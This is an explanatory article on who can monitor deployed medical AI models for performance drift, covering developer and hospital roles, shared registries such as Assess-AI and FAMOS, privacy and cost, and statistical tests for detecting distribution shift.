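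With this information a developer can detect unfamiliar objects, a failing camera, different road layouts in a new city, or a loss of performance after a software release. Waymo is both developer and operator, because it runs a taxi service with its own driving software. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an angle, and the software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Waymo found the cause and had updated its whole fleet by mid-January. If two hospitals' models made the same rare error on the same day, neither hospital would probably ever learn of the other's error.

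Even a developer with all the data can need outsiders to find failures. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, which had video from cameras on its buses, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times, including some after Waymo had changed its software to prevent this. It is unclear how many of these incidents Waymo had already found in its own records, but a system that flags footage based on hard braking or collisions could miss a car that passes a bus smoothly.

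A car company chooses the cameras on its cars, but a developer of hospital software rarely chooses the equipment that supplies its data. Each of the 40 hospitals buys its own scanners and laboratory equipment and connects the model to its own record system. The American College of Radiology says that technical standards exist to ease such connections but few practices have adopted them widely, and that access to health records and outcomes is uneven. A radiologist's final report can be used to check many image-reading models, but a risk score may be impossible to check unless someone follows the patient over time.

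### Data that do not reach the developer

The main objection to monitoring by the developer is that most developers of hospital software receive neither the live inputs nor the outcomes. In their comment, the radiologists mention that "some vendors" have agreements with hospitals to use images and final reports to improve their models, which implies that others do not. Without such an agreement, the vendor with 40 customers may know less about how well its model is performing than any one of those customers does.

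Privacy law is part of the reason, although it allows some sharing. According to AdvaMed, US rules let a hospital give patient data to a contractor for purposes such as the hospital's own quality assessment, provided the contractor does not use the data for its own ends. A vendor could probably measure its model's accuracy for one hospital on those terms. Using the records of all 40 hospitals to improve the product is harder to classify, because it resembles research, which has stricter rules. AdvaMed says that hospitals unsure which rules apply must accept delays or risk a penalty. It wants the government to count developing and validating AI models as part of a hospital's operations.

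Removing patients' identities makes data easier to share but can remove the evidence of drift. The simpler of the two legal methods keeps only the year of each date and deletes most of the postcode. A vendor with such data could compare 2025 with 2026, but could not see that a change began the week a laboratory replaced its analyser. The other method can preserve dates, but the hospital usually has to hire an expert to certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

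Device logs are easier to obtain, but they can show that something has changed without showing whether it matters. At the rates in the vendor's tests, each of the 40 hospitals gets 675 flags a year. Suppose one hospital's log shows 850. An outbreak that doubled the number of sick patients would produce that total with the model working as well as before, but so would a fault that raised the false-alarm rate among healthy patients from 10% to nearly 14%. The vendor needs diagnoses, or at least a call to the hospital, to tell the two apart.

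The vendor cannot solve the problem by repeating its own tests either. A fixed model that runs on the same test cases every month will normally give the same answers, whatever is happening at the hospitals. The College of American Pathologists makes a similar point about checking laboratories around the world with identical specimens. This works for most laboratory tests, but an AI model depends on the statistical details of local data, so its results on outside cases may not reflect its local performance. Sending artificial patients through a hospital's full installation would be more useful because it could expose an error in the glucose conversion, but it would not reveal that the real patients had become older.

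Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, recommends periodic revalidation in which manufacturers do not get access to patient data and health systems do not see the device's code. However, the manufacturer would then have to rely on hospitals to provide suitable cases and correct diagnoses, which may be the hardest part for the small hospitals that most need its help.

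## The case for shared monitoring and independent registries

Hospitals usually lack the developer's knowledge of the model, and developers usually lack the hospitals' live data and outcomes. Some people conclude that neither can monitor a model well alone. They want both to monitor the model, share what they know, and send results to an independent body that can compare hospitals.

The law professor Nicholson Price argues for much of this in *Distributed Governance of Medical AI* (2022), starting from the limits of a central regulator. The FDA never reviews many of the models that hospitals use, such as those they build themselves. A national review also cannot establish how well a model will work in each hospital. A model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs from one standard camera may do as well in Alabama as in Boston, but the performance of a model that predicts sepsis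 depends much more on where it is used. It is not always obvious how much location matters. Spotting skin cancer in photographs sounds like the same task everywhere, but patients' skin colour makes a large difference.

Price therefore called local oversight an essential complement to national regulation. But he thought leaving each site to create its own oversight was "a recipe for failure", because sites' resources vary so much. His examples all came from academic medical centres. At Michigan, a committee ran each new model in the background for at least six months before deciding whether to use it. Few small hospitals could do the same, so Price wanted policymakers to help them.

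The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which has more than 5,500 members, made similar recommendations in its reply to the FDA's request for comments. AMIA (2025) called for continuous checks for drift, local committees of clinicians and technical experts, and notice to users of each update and its effect on performance. It also supported data sharing between institutions and combined reports on drift. For models that change after release, it suggested something like pharmacovigilance, the tracking of side effects in drugs already on sale. AMIA did not say who should compile the combined reports or pay for them.

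Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that a brief on liability from the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities for preventing harm, because much of the development and deployment of these tools is outside a physician's control. The AMA also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. These clauses oblige one party to a contract to cover the other's losses from legal claims, so a hospital that signs one in the vendor's favour may pay for the vendor's mistakes. If responsibility for monitoring were also assigned to whoever controls the change, the developer would have to tell customers about a new version, and the hospital would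 have to notice that a new scanner had changed its images.

### One hospital and forty

Part of the case for comparing hospitals is arithmetic. Each of the 40 hospitals in the earlier example has 250 sick patients a year. The model normally flags 80% of them (its sensitivity), or 200 patients per hospital and 8,000 in all. If sensitivity falls to 60% at one hospital, perhaps because of an error in the glucose conversion, the model flags only 150 sick patients there.

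A vendor that sees only the total finds 7,950 instead of 8,000, so the combined sensitivity is 79.5%. Whether that is more than bad luck depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the random variation in a measured rate. For a true rate p and n patients it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.80 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.004. The fall of 0.005 is 1.25 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about one year in ten. In the hospital's figures, n is 250 and the standard error is 0.025. The local fall of 0.20 is about 8 standard errors, which chance would practically never produce.

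Rare faults, by contrast, are easier to detect in the hospitals' combined data. Suppose the model fails on 1 case in 2,000, say on patients with a particular implant. A single hospital would see the fault 2.5 times a year, and its staff would probably treat each case as an isolated error. All 40 hospitals together would see it 100 times a year, often enough for someone to notice the link to the implant. Small general declines are also easier to detect in the combined data. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 78% everywhere, the model would flag five fewer sick patients a year at each hospital, which is less than one standard error. Across all 40 hospitals it would flag 200 fewer, or five standard errors.

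A registry can reveal a collapse in performance at one hospital that an average can hide, as well as a fault affecting every hospital that one hospital's records may not reveal. It can do this if it labels every result with the hospital and model version, then examines the hospitals both separately and together. The pattern across hospitals also helps to find the cause, as in the earlier example of six hospitals that installed the same laboratory update. If only one hospital's results fall, the cause is probably local.

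However, checking 40 hospitals separately produces more false alarms. If the registry flags every hospital whose yearly sensitivity is two standard errors below normal, it will flag about one hospital a year by chance when nothing has changed. A limit of three standard errors would cut that to about one every 20 years. The fall to 60% would exceed either limit in a full year's data, but a year is too long to wait. In one month, with about 21 sick patients, the fall is only 2.3 standard errors, so the registry would usually miss it under the stricter limit. After three months, it is about four standard errors.

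Comparison with other hospitals also fails when they all change together. When COVID-19 raised sepsis alerts across much of the 24-hospital group in Wong and colleagues' study, a hospital with a typical increase would have looked normal beside the others. The registry therefore also needs each hospital's earlier figures or the developer's test results. Earlier figures also matter because hospitals can differ without anything being wrong. Michigan and Emory, for example, needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases.

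### What problem reports leave out

The US already has a national database of medical device problems, the FDA's MAUDE, which collects reports of deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause them. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, explains why it reveals little about how well AI devices perform. Manufacturers submit almost 97% of the reports, and hospitals do not have to report malfunctions. Price cites a study by Boris Babic and colleagues, who found that 98% of reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 concerned five devices and that most described the error only as a "malfunction". Nearly a third of reports on devices of all kinds arrive late, usually by more than six months. Delays that long are a problem for AI devices, since 43% of their recalls come within a year of clearance.

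Even complete and punctual reports would be limited because they describe failures without counting successes. At the hospital where sensitivity fell to 60%, the model misses 100 sick patients a year instead of 50. Since the model always missed some patients, no single miss proves that its performance has changed. To detect the fall in sensitivity, someone has to know how many sick patients there were in total.

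A registry of routine results supplies that number. Price would also like hospitals to share good results, such as unusually high accuracy in one group of patients, so that others can learn from them. A database of failures would not include those results.

### The Assess-AI registry

The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched such a registry, Assess-AI, in November 2024. According to ACR (2026), it now covers a dozen uses of AI in imaging, including detecting bleeding in the skull, collapsed lungs and neck fractures.

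According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a hospital installs ACR's software on its own system and submits the AI tool's results, the text of the radiologists' reports, patient demographics and technical details of the scans. A large language model reads each report and answers a narrow question, such as whether the radiologist found bleeding in the skull. ACR compares the answer with the AI tool's result. The hospital then receives its rate of agreement, the national rate, and the rate at similar hospitals, such as those in the same region or with the same level of trauma care. ACR also tracks the hospital's imaging equipment, protocols and software versions.

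Outcomes arrive quickly under this design because radiologists already write the reports, so nobody has to label cases by hand. The registry also keeps the date of each scan, which is the only protected health information it requires. A hospital can therefore check whether agreement fell in the week it replaced a scanner.

But agreement with the language model's reading is an imperfect measure of accuracy. ACR calls that reading a "surrogate ground truth" because the model infers the findings from the report and can make mistakes. Radiologists who see the AI tool's result before writing their reports may also start to accept its errors, so agreement would rise as accuracy fell. And if ACR switched to a different language model, agreement could change at every hospital at once even if the scanners, patients and AI tools stayed the same.

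The registry's national dashboard is also poorly suited to finding a fault in one product. ACR's *Assess AI Report User Guide* describes a monthly view that combines anonymised data from all hospitals and all vendors. If three vendors had equal shares of the market for tools that detect bleeding in the skull and one vendor's tool deteriorated, the combined rate would change only a third as much as that tool's own rate. The vendor would need figures for its own product, by hospital and by version. ACR does offer developers performance reports drawn from local practices, which may be the most valuable part of the service for a developer that otherwise receives no outcomes.

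The same registry would be harder to build for sepsis, because no routine document reliably shows whether a patient had it. Hospitals would have to agree on one of the competing definitions before they could make meaningful comparisons.

### A federated system in two NHS trusts

Another design, federated monitoring, keeps patients' data inside the hospital. Each hospital analyses its own cases and sends only summaries to a central dashboard. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated this at two large NHS trusts in the UK with two commercial tools for reading chest X-rays. They ran old X-rays, 898 from one trust and 564 from the other, through the tools as if they were new. Several of the authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

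The platform monitored the inputs by converting each image into a set of numbers describing its appearance and flagging images that lay far from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first trust. Most of these had an identifiable problem, usually a badly positioned patient. The paper reports the share as 90%, but its own counts appear to give 66 of 78, or 85%. The flags are useful for quality control, but they are not evidence of drift, because the researchers used the same images to set a threshold that slightly fewer than one in ten would exceed. The platform would have flagged about as many whether or not the images had changed over time.

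To monitor the outputs, the platform kept a running total for each finding, known as a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart. A simple model used a patient's age and sex to estimate the probability that the AI tool would report the finding. Each positive result raised the total and each negative result lowered it, by an amount that depended on how much more or less likely the result would be if the odds of a report had doubled. If the estimated probability is 10%, doubling the odds makes it 18.2%, so a positive result adds ln(0.182/0.10), or about 0.60, and a negative result adds ln(0.818/0.90), or about −0.10. The total therefore falls if one result in ten is positive and rises if two are. A total that crosses a set limit triggers a signal. The researchers also ran charts for halved odds, to detect a tool that had begun to report the finding too rarely.

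The charts signalled a change in three findings for one vendor's tool and one finding for the other's, though neither vendor had updated its tool. The researchers set each chart's limit to give about a 5% chance of a false alarm. They ran many charts and did not correct for the number, so chance may explain some or all of the four signals.

In the study, four readers at each trust also reviewed 180 X-rays apiece, in ten sessions over three months, and accepted or rejected the AI tool's findings. Agreement with the tool stayed level at the first trust but rose at the second, from about 70% to just over 80% on the fitted trend. The readers at the second trust were senior trainees who fitted the reviews around clinical duties, so they may have become less careful. Or they may have learned when the tool was right. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no independent diagnoses.

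The study established that the software can run inside two hospitals and update a dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrives. It did not compare inputs and outputs between the hospitals, which is a large part of the case for a shared system, because the platform kept its raw data for 30 days and the researchers went to extract the second trust's data after that deadline. They also did not plant a known fault to see whether the platform would catch it.

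### ECRI's contract with the FDA

Assess-AI covers one specialty, and a company makes the FAMOS platform. The nonprofit ECRI may be able to cover more devices and have less of a stake in the results. Health Data Management reports that ECRI, under an FDA contract, is looking for US hospitals to help build a framework meant to measure devices' performance over time where clinicians use them. When ECRI's Marcus Schabacker described the contract in November 2026, he gave no timetable, value or hospital names, so the framework is still a plan.

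ECRI has also begun accepting reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems, and the first have arrived. The two projects could complement each other, because regular measurement can reveal a gradual decline that nobody at the bedside would notice, and a nurse can report on the first day a failure that would take months to show in the statistics.

### What the parties have to send

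Whichever body sits in the middle, it cannot detect much unless the developer and the operator both supply information. The table lists the minimum.

| Sent by | Information | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reference summary: the spread of each main input, the share of missing values, and accuracy by patient group | 400 of the 90,000 training patients were over 90 | The hospital compares its own patients and treats scores for thinly covered groups with caution |
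| Developer | Version notices | A retrained model replaces the old one on 4 May | The hospital can separate the effect of an update from a change in its patients |
| Developer | Known failure modes | Scores are unreliable until the patient has a blood count | The hospital counts how often this happens |
| Operator | Input statistics | The median glucose value drops from 90 to 5 in a week | The developer or registry spots a broken data feed and checks other hospitals for the same fault |
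| Operator | Outcomes | 250 patients had the disease, and the model flagged 150 of them | The developer or registry measures sensitivity and compares it with earlier figures |
| Operator | Local events | The laboratory installed a new analyser on 12 March | The developer or registry looks for a cause near the date of a change |

A reference summary would show a hospital if its patients were much older than the training patients, but it cannot support every two-sample test because it does not show how the inputs vary together. Schabacker wants suppliers to disclose something like a nutrition label, which would serve as such a summary, but many do not yet do so. Of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, fewer than a third came with results by sex and fewer than a quarter with results by age, according to a study cited by Price.

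Local events should include changes in staffing and routine as well as new equipment. In another study that Price cites, most problems reported to the FDA with AI devices were technical, but those involving human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm a patient. If a ward stopped responding to alerts at night, the model's inputs and outputs might not reveal it.

In principle the vendor could arrange this with each of its 40 customers, and contracts can require it where the law does not. But a hospital with tools from 20 vendors might then have to prepare 20 sets of figures in different formats, whereas with a registry it could prepare one set. The registry could also warn a hospital that had never heard of the one where the fault first appeared.

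### Privacy and trade secrets

Hospitals may worry that sharing outcomes exposes their patients, but the calculation for the 40 hospitals needs only the number of patients at each who had the disease and the number of those the model flagged. Very small counts still need care, since a count for the only patient over 90 with a rare disease might identify that person. Assess-AI needs the text of reports as well as counts. ACR lets hospitals preview the data before sending them, and it says that the companies behind the language models do not get access to them. Hospitals remain responsible for removing names and other identifiers.

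Sending only summaries can make later analysis impossible. The FAMOS team could not go back to the second trust's raw data after the platform had deleted them. A hospital in a federated system therefore has to keep its detailed records long enough to investigate an alarm, even if those records never leave the hospital.

Vendors worry instead that a detailed account of the training data might help a competitor and that a list of failure modes might put off buyers. But a registry can measure accuracy without the model's code, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model. In his 2026 article, Price calls it "deeply unhelpful" to treat information about AI performance as something to own and keep secret. He suggests that the government could make sharing a condition of approval for developers and of funding for hospitals. The AMA takes a similar view in its policy on explaining AI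 decisions. According to Hearing Review's *AMA adopts new policy for transparency in AI tools for medical care*, the AMA accepts that intellectual property deserves protection, but not at the expense of transparency, and wants third parties to judge whether a tool is explainable.

A vendor can often still refuse these proposals. It might be more willing to share sensitive details in confidence with an independent body, which would send hospitals only the resulting warnings. This would protect the vendor's secrets fairly well, but hospitals would have to trust the body's judgement about what to pass on.

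### Who pays

Joining a registry is cheap compared with building a monitoring system. ACR charges between $1,500 and $12,500 for Assess-AI, depending on the number of radiologists and imaging sites, plus a one-time $500 fee for hospitals new to its registries. Many hospitals are also already connected to ACR. AHRA's *ARCH-AI Assess-AI Helping Hospital Administrators Advance Responsible AI in Medical Imaging* notes that thousands of imaging facilities take part in ACR's other registries, such as those on radiation dose and mammography.

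The fee leaves out the staff who install the software, check the data and look into bad results. Price cites a 2017 estimate of $90,000 to validate one kidney model and fit it into a hospital's workflow. A registry would remove only part of that cost. Price adds that insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so poorer hospitals may be unable to afford it and richer ones have little reason to do it. He proposes that Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for the use of AI on condition that hospitals report how it performs. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, notes that the UK, the EU and the US have all moved more of their oversight of medical AI to the period after authorisation. He thinks this could benefit patients and developers, but only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring.

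Hospitals will also share data in exchange for something they want. Epic offers Cosmos, a tool that predicts a patient's course from the records of similar patients, only to customers that contribute de-identified records. The data Epic gains from many hospitals could help it improve its other models. Price sees a problem if only one company can learn on this scale. An independent registry would spread the benefit more widely, but it would have to offer hospitals something comparable, and a benchmark report is probably less attractive than a prediction tool.

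Voluntary membership creates another problem. If mostly large, well-staffed hospitals join, the national benchmark will describe those hospitals. A rural hospital that compares itself with the benchmark may then mistake an ordinary difference in patients for a fault in the model. Other rural hospitals may never join, and so never learn that their models are failing.

### When everyone is responsible

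The more parties take part in monitoring, the easier it is for each to assume that another is watching. The vendor may rely on the registry to catch a fall in sensitivity, and the hospital may assume the system is working because the registry has reported no problem. The FAMOS study lost data through a similar gap in responsibility, on a small scale. The platform deleted its data on schedule, and nobody had arranged to save them first. Luis and colleagues recommend that future projects set retention rules in advance and extract the data automatically.

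The AMA gives each party its own duties. In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen propose a default rule for when something still goes wrong. Hospitals would be broadly liable for negligent injuries that occur on their premises, provided they had the information they needed to adapt and monitor the model. If a developer kept that information secret, liability would shift to the developer. This would give a vendor that knew its model's data included only 400 patients over 90 a financial reason to disclose this, and would give a hospital that received the warning a reason to act on it.

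The rule does not define the registry's obligations. A registry cannot switch off or retrain a model, so its usefulness depends on how quickly it alerts those who can. At the hospital where the model's sensitivity fell to 60%, the model misses about four more sick patients a month than it did before. If the drop becomes clear after three months but nobody opens the dashboard until the annual review, the model will miss nearly 40 additional patients in the meantime.

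## Can shift be detected without the training data?

A hospital that has never seen a vendor's training data can detect that its own patients have changed since it began using the model. But it cannot tell whether those patients ever resembled the ones in the training data without some information from the vendor. Both checks use two-sample tests, which estimate whether two datasets could have come from the same distribution.

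The test compares a reference sample with a set of live cases. The analyst computes a test statistic, which measures how different the two sets are, and then works out how often chance alone would produce a value at least that large if nothing had changed. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, the analyst treats the result as an alarm. This 5% threshold is the significance level, and it is also the rate of false alarms. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size.

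These tests do not need the outcomes of live cases, so a hospital can run them within weeks. But they miss a pure concept shift, in which neither the inputs nor the model's scores change. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022), a paper on when to pay experts to check a model's answers, notes that nobody can detect such a change without outcomes.

### Testing one feature at a time

Suppose that one type of scanner used to supply 20% of a hospital's images and now supplies 30%. To detect the change, the analyst needs n cases in each sample:

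n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new shares, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from a significance level of 5% and the 0.84 from a power of 80%. For a rise from 20% to 30%, n is about 293 cases per sample. A hospital with 5,000 cases a year, like each of the 40 in the earlier example, sees that many in about three weeks. A rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 cases per sample, more than the hospital sees in a year.

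For a numerical input such as age, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every age z, it compares the share of patients aged z or younger in the two samples, and it takes the largest difference:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If 80% of the earlier patients and 68% of the recent ones are 75 or younger, D is at least 0.12. With a month's cases (417) in each sample, any D above about 0.09 is significant at the 5% level, so the test would detect that the patients have become older.

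Most models have many inputs, and each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. With 50 independent inputs, none of which has changed, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each test then uses a level of 0.05/50 = 0.001, and the probability of a false alarm drops to 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.049. The correction reduces power, so the scanner test requires about 640 cases in each sample instead of 293.

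Repeating the tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs the 50 corrected tests every month runs 600 a year, and if they are independent it has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends control charts, such as the running totals in the FAMOS study, with limits chosen to keep false alarms below a set rate. For systems with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues suggest procedures that limit the proportion of alarms that are false, a less demanding goal than preventing every false alarm.

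Very large samples cause a different problem, because even trivial differences become statistically significant. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner et al., 2024) therefore replaces significance tests with measures of how large a difference is.

Some inputs should be left out of the test. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) tried several tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. When they ran the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each column, it raised an alarm at every point they checked, whether or not they had planted a change there. They attributed this to columns that work like identification numbers, which differ between any two stretches of the table. A hospital would get the same result if it left the patient number among the inputs.

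### Testing whole cases

Single-feature tests can also miss a change in how the inputs combine. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are old, and at first these are the patients with high glucose. Later, the young half has high glucose instead. Half of the patients are still old and half still have high glucose, so no single-feature test would detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It uses a kernel, a function k that gives the similarity of two cases as a number between 0 and 1. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they become more different. For m old cases x and n new cases x′, the estimate is

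MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ k(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of a case with itself. In words, this is the average similarity among old cases, plus the average similarity among new cases, minus twice the average similarity between old and new. If both samples come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. If old cases have an average similarity of 0.50 to each other, new cases also 0.50, and old to new only 0.44, the result is 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.88 = 0.12.

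To test whether an MMD² of 0.12 could be due to chance, the analyst mixes the two samples, splits them at random and recomputes it, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 0.12 or more, the difference is statistically significant.

The exact calculation compares every pair of cases, so ten times as many cases take a hundred times as much computation. Pullu and colleagues therefore also used an approximation that converts each row into 200 numbers, called random Fourier features, and compares the averages of those numbers in the two samples. It performed best of their five tests. When the changes they added to the data were large, it raised an alarm at 80% of the points with a change and 3% of those without. It was unreliable when the changes affected less than 0.6% of rows. The changes were in an artificial outcome column, not in the inputs, so a hospital would need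 outcomes to run the test the same way.

The analyst can also compare whole cases by training a classifier to tell old ones from new ones, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If nothing has changed, the classifier should do no better than chance. On 200 test cases, half old and half new, chance accuracy usually falls between 43% and 57%, so an accuracy of 60% would be evidence of a shift.

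The classifier also helps explain the shift, because the analyst can look at the cases it most confidently identifies as new. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) did this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits whose training and test sets are supposed to be alike. The tests found a difference between the two sets, and many of the most unusual images were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right.

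### Testing the model's outputs

An analyst can also ignore the inputs and compare the model's scores on old and new cases. The scores reduce a large image to a few numbers that reflect the features affecting the model's answers. A change in a feature the model hardly uses barely moves the scores.

*Failing Loudly* was an early systematic comparison of these methods. Rabanser and colleagues altered MNIST digits and small colour photographs in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images or removing most examples of one class, and measured how often each method detected the change at the 5% level. Testing the model's outputs one by one, with a Bonferroni correction, worked best overall. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images and 70% with 1,000. Testing every pixel detected 36% and 54%, the classifier 21% and 51%, and the best version of MMD 43% and 61%. Small shifts were much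 harder to detect. Even 10,000 images revealed only 10% of the shifts that consisted of slight noise.

Pullu and colleagues repeated part of this comparison and came within three to five percentage points of the original results on average. Later studies with other data reach different conclusions about which method is best. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026), a model that classified aerial photographs dropped from 98% accuracy to 84% on photographs from a different collection. One test detected the difference reliably from 16 photographs at a time, while another needed many more. Methods that judged each photograph separately did poorly, with AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77.

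Tests on outputs can miss a shift if the scores keep the same overall distribution. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) therefore describes two monitors, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a classifier's scores and an MMD test on its embeddings (the lists of numbers a neural network computes to summarise images or text). Both compare recent cases with a fixed reference stored beforehand. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compares how much each input contributed to the predictions on training data and on new data. This was more sensitive to changes in the model's behaviour than comparing the data directly, but it requires both the training data and the model.

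### The operator's choice of reference

All of these tests work with any reference sample, but they detect only shifts relative to that sample. The easiest sample for a hospital to use is its images from the first month of use. Suppose a scanner that supplied 20% of the training images supplies 30% of the hospital's images from the first day onward. A test comparing the second month with the first will correctly find no change, even though the hospital's images differ from the training data.

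The first month may also be a poor reference. If the software converts glucose values wrongly from the start, the wrong values become the reference, and the alarm will sound when somebody corrects them. A model that starts in January has winter patients as its reference. A hospital can avoid the seasonal problem by running the model on a full year of past records before launch, but it still can't tell from those records how its patients differ from the training data. Measuring accuracy in silent mode would reveal a poor fit, but the hospital would have to wait for outcomes.

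The hospital must also decide whether to use a fixed reference or one that moves. Ginart and colleagues compare the latest 75 confidence scores with the 75 before them. This needs no training data, and it suits models that run on a supplier's servers, which often return little more than a score. But a moving reference can miss slow change. Suppose the scanner's share of cases rises by one percentage point a month, from 20% to 30%. With 417 cases a month, the difference between two months varies randomly by about three points, so comparing each month with the one before is likely to miss the rise. After ten monthly rises, the share is ten points higher than in the first month, which is easy to detect if the first month is the reference.

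COVID-19 provides a real example. Merkow and colleagues studied 90,581 sets of chest X-rays from Massachusetts General Hospital, using the last three months of 2019 as a fixed reference. Their measure of difference rose in mid-March 2020 and was still high in mid-2021. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that used a moving reference at a hospital system in Ontario. The test raised one alarm after COVID-19 arrived and another after the first wave ended, both with a delay. A hospital needs a fixed reference to tell whether conditions are still unfamiliar, but a moving one is better for dating each change.

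Neither team used the model's training data as the reference, so detecting later change does not require the training data. However, both teams had trained or fine-tuned their model on earlier X-rays from the same hospitals. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere cannot assume that its reference data resemble the training data.

Kore and colleagues also showed how many cases a hospital may need to detect a shift. They added male patients to one sample in steps, up to an extra 50%. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, the test detected the change once the addition reached 40%, but with 500 it didn't detect the change at any step. A small radiology department might take months to produce 4,000 chest X-rays.

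### What the developer could supply

Even the developer should usually compare live data with held-out cases rather than with the training data. A model tends to fit its training cases better than new ones and score them more confidently, so comparing live scores with training scores can suggest a shift that does not exist. Rabanser and colleagues fitted their methods to the training images but used held-out images for the comparison. An operator therefore needs cases from the same source as the training data, or a summary of those cases, but not the training set itself.

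The developer's sample is also likely to be much larger than the one a hospital collects in its first month. If the reference sample is so large that the 20% figure is practically exact, the scanner test takes about 137 live cases instead of 293. The hospital would have its result in ten days, and would also learn whether its cases differed from the developer's from the start.

The table shows how little each test needs from the developer.

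| Test | What it needs from the reference sample | The least a developer could send |
|---|---|---|
| Single features | The distribution of each input | A percentage or histogram for each input |
| Exact MMD | Individual cases | Embeddings of a few thousand cases |
| Approximate MMD | The averages of the random features | A list of a few hundred averages and the formula behind them |
| Old-versus-new classifier | Individual cases to train and test on | Embeddings of a few thousand cases |
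| Model outputs | The distribution of scores | A histogram of scores for each output |

The histogram of scores may be the most practical thing for the developer to share, because it contains no patient records and the hospital already has its own scores to compare with it. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* proposes a similar comparison, between the results at each clinic and a known and controlled distribution. A simple way to compare two histograms is to add up the smaller bar in each range. If the developer's scores are 60% low, 30% medium and 10% high, and a clinic's are 50%, 30% and 20%, the overlap is 50 + 30 + 10 = 90%. As with a change in the number of flags, the clinic would still have to look for the cause of any difference.

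Histograms of each input would help to find the reason for a shift, but they would miss the change in the earlier example, where patients' age and glucose changed only in combination. The averages used in approximate MMD could reveal such a change without exposing individual records. The developer would also have to send an alarm threshold, which it could find by comparing random subsets of its own data. Pullu and colleagues had no reason to try this, since they held both samples.

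Small counts in a summary could still identify patients, so Subasri and colleagues suppressed every count of ten or fewer in their Toronto study. A summary can also embarrass the developer by showing which patients the training data left out.

Embeddings allow stronger tests but reveal more. Each one describes a single patient's scan, perhaps in enough detail to match the scan with another copy or to infer the patient's age or illness. The developer and the hospital also have to compute embeddings with the same network. Merkow and colleagues used an existing medical-image model, so each hospital doesn't have to train its own. If both parties used such a model, they could compare embeddings without the developer revealing how its product works internally.

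A shared test set of real cases with known outcomes would support every test in the table. A hospital could also run those cases through its own installation and check that the answers match the developer's, which would expose an error in the glucose conversion on the first day. *Suitability Filter* (2025) uses such a labelled set to judge whether accuracy has fallen on new cases whose outcomes are unknown. But the developer would have to get permission to distribute the records, and a competitor might train on them. Once the records were distributed, the developer could no longer use them as an unseen test of its next version.

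A hospital could instead send its histograms or embeddings to the developer, which would run the same tests and get the same results. The privacy risk would then be to the hospital's patients.

### Koch and colleagues on retinal images

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024), Koch, Baumgartner and Berens ran the most detailed medical comparison of these tests, a simulation. They used 130,486 retinal photographs that the company EyePACS had collected from 31,805 patients at several hospitals in California. They first trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The model's sensitivity to cases serious enough to refer ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, so a change in the mix of patients could change its overall performance.

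They then simulated shifts by filling the "live" sample with one group only, such as women, patients with other eye diseases, or images of merely adequate quality. The reference also contained images of each kind, so searching for unusual individual images would not have worked. They compared an old-versus-new classifier, a version of MMD with a trained kernel, and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the grading model's outputs.

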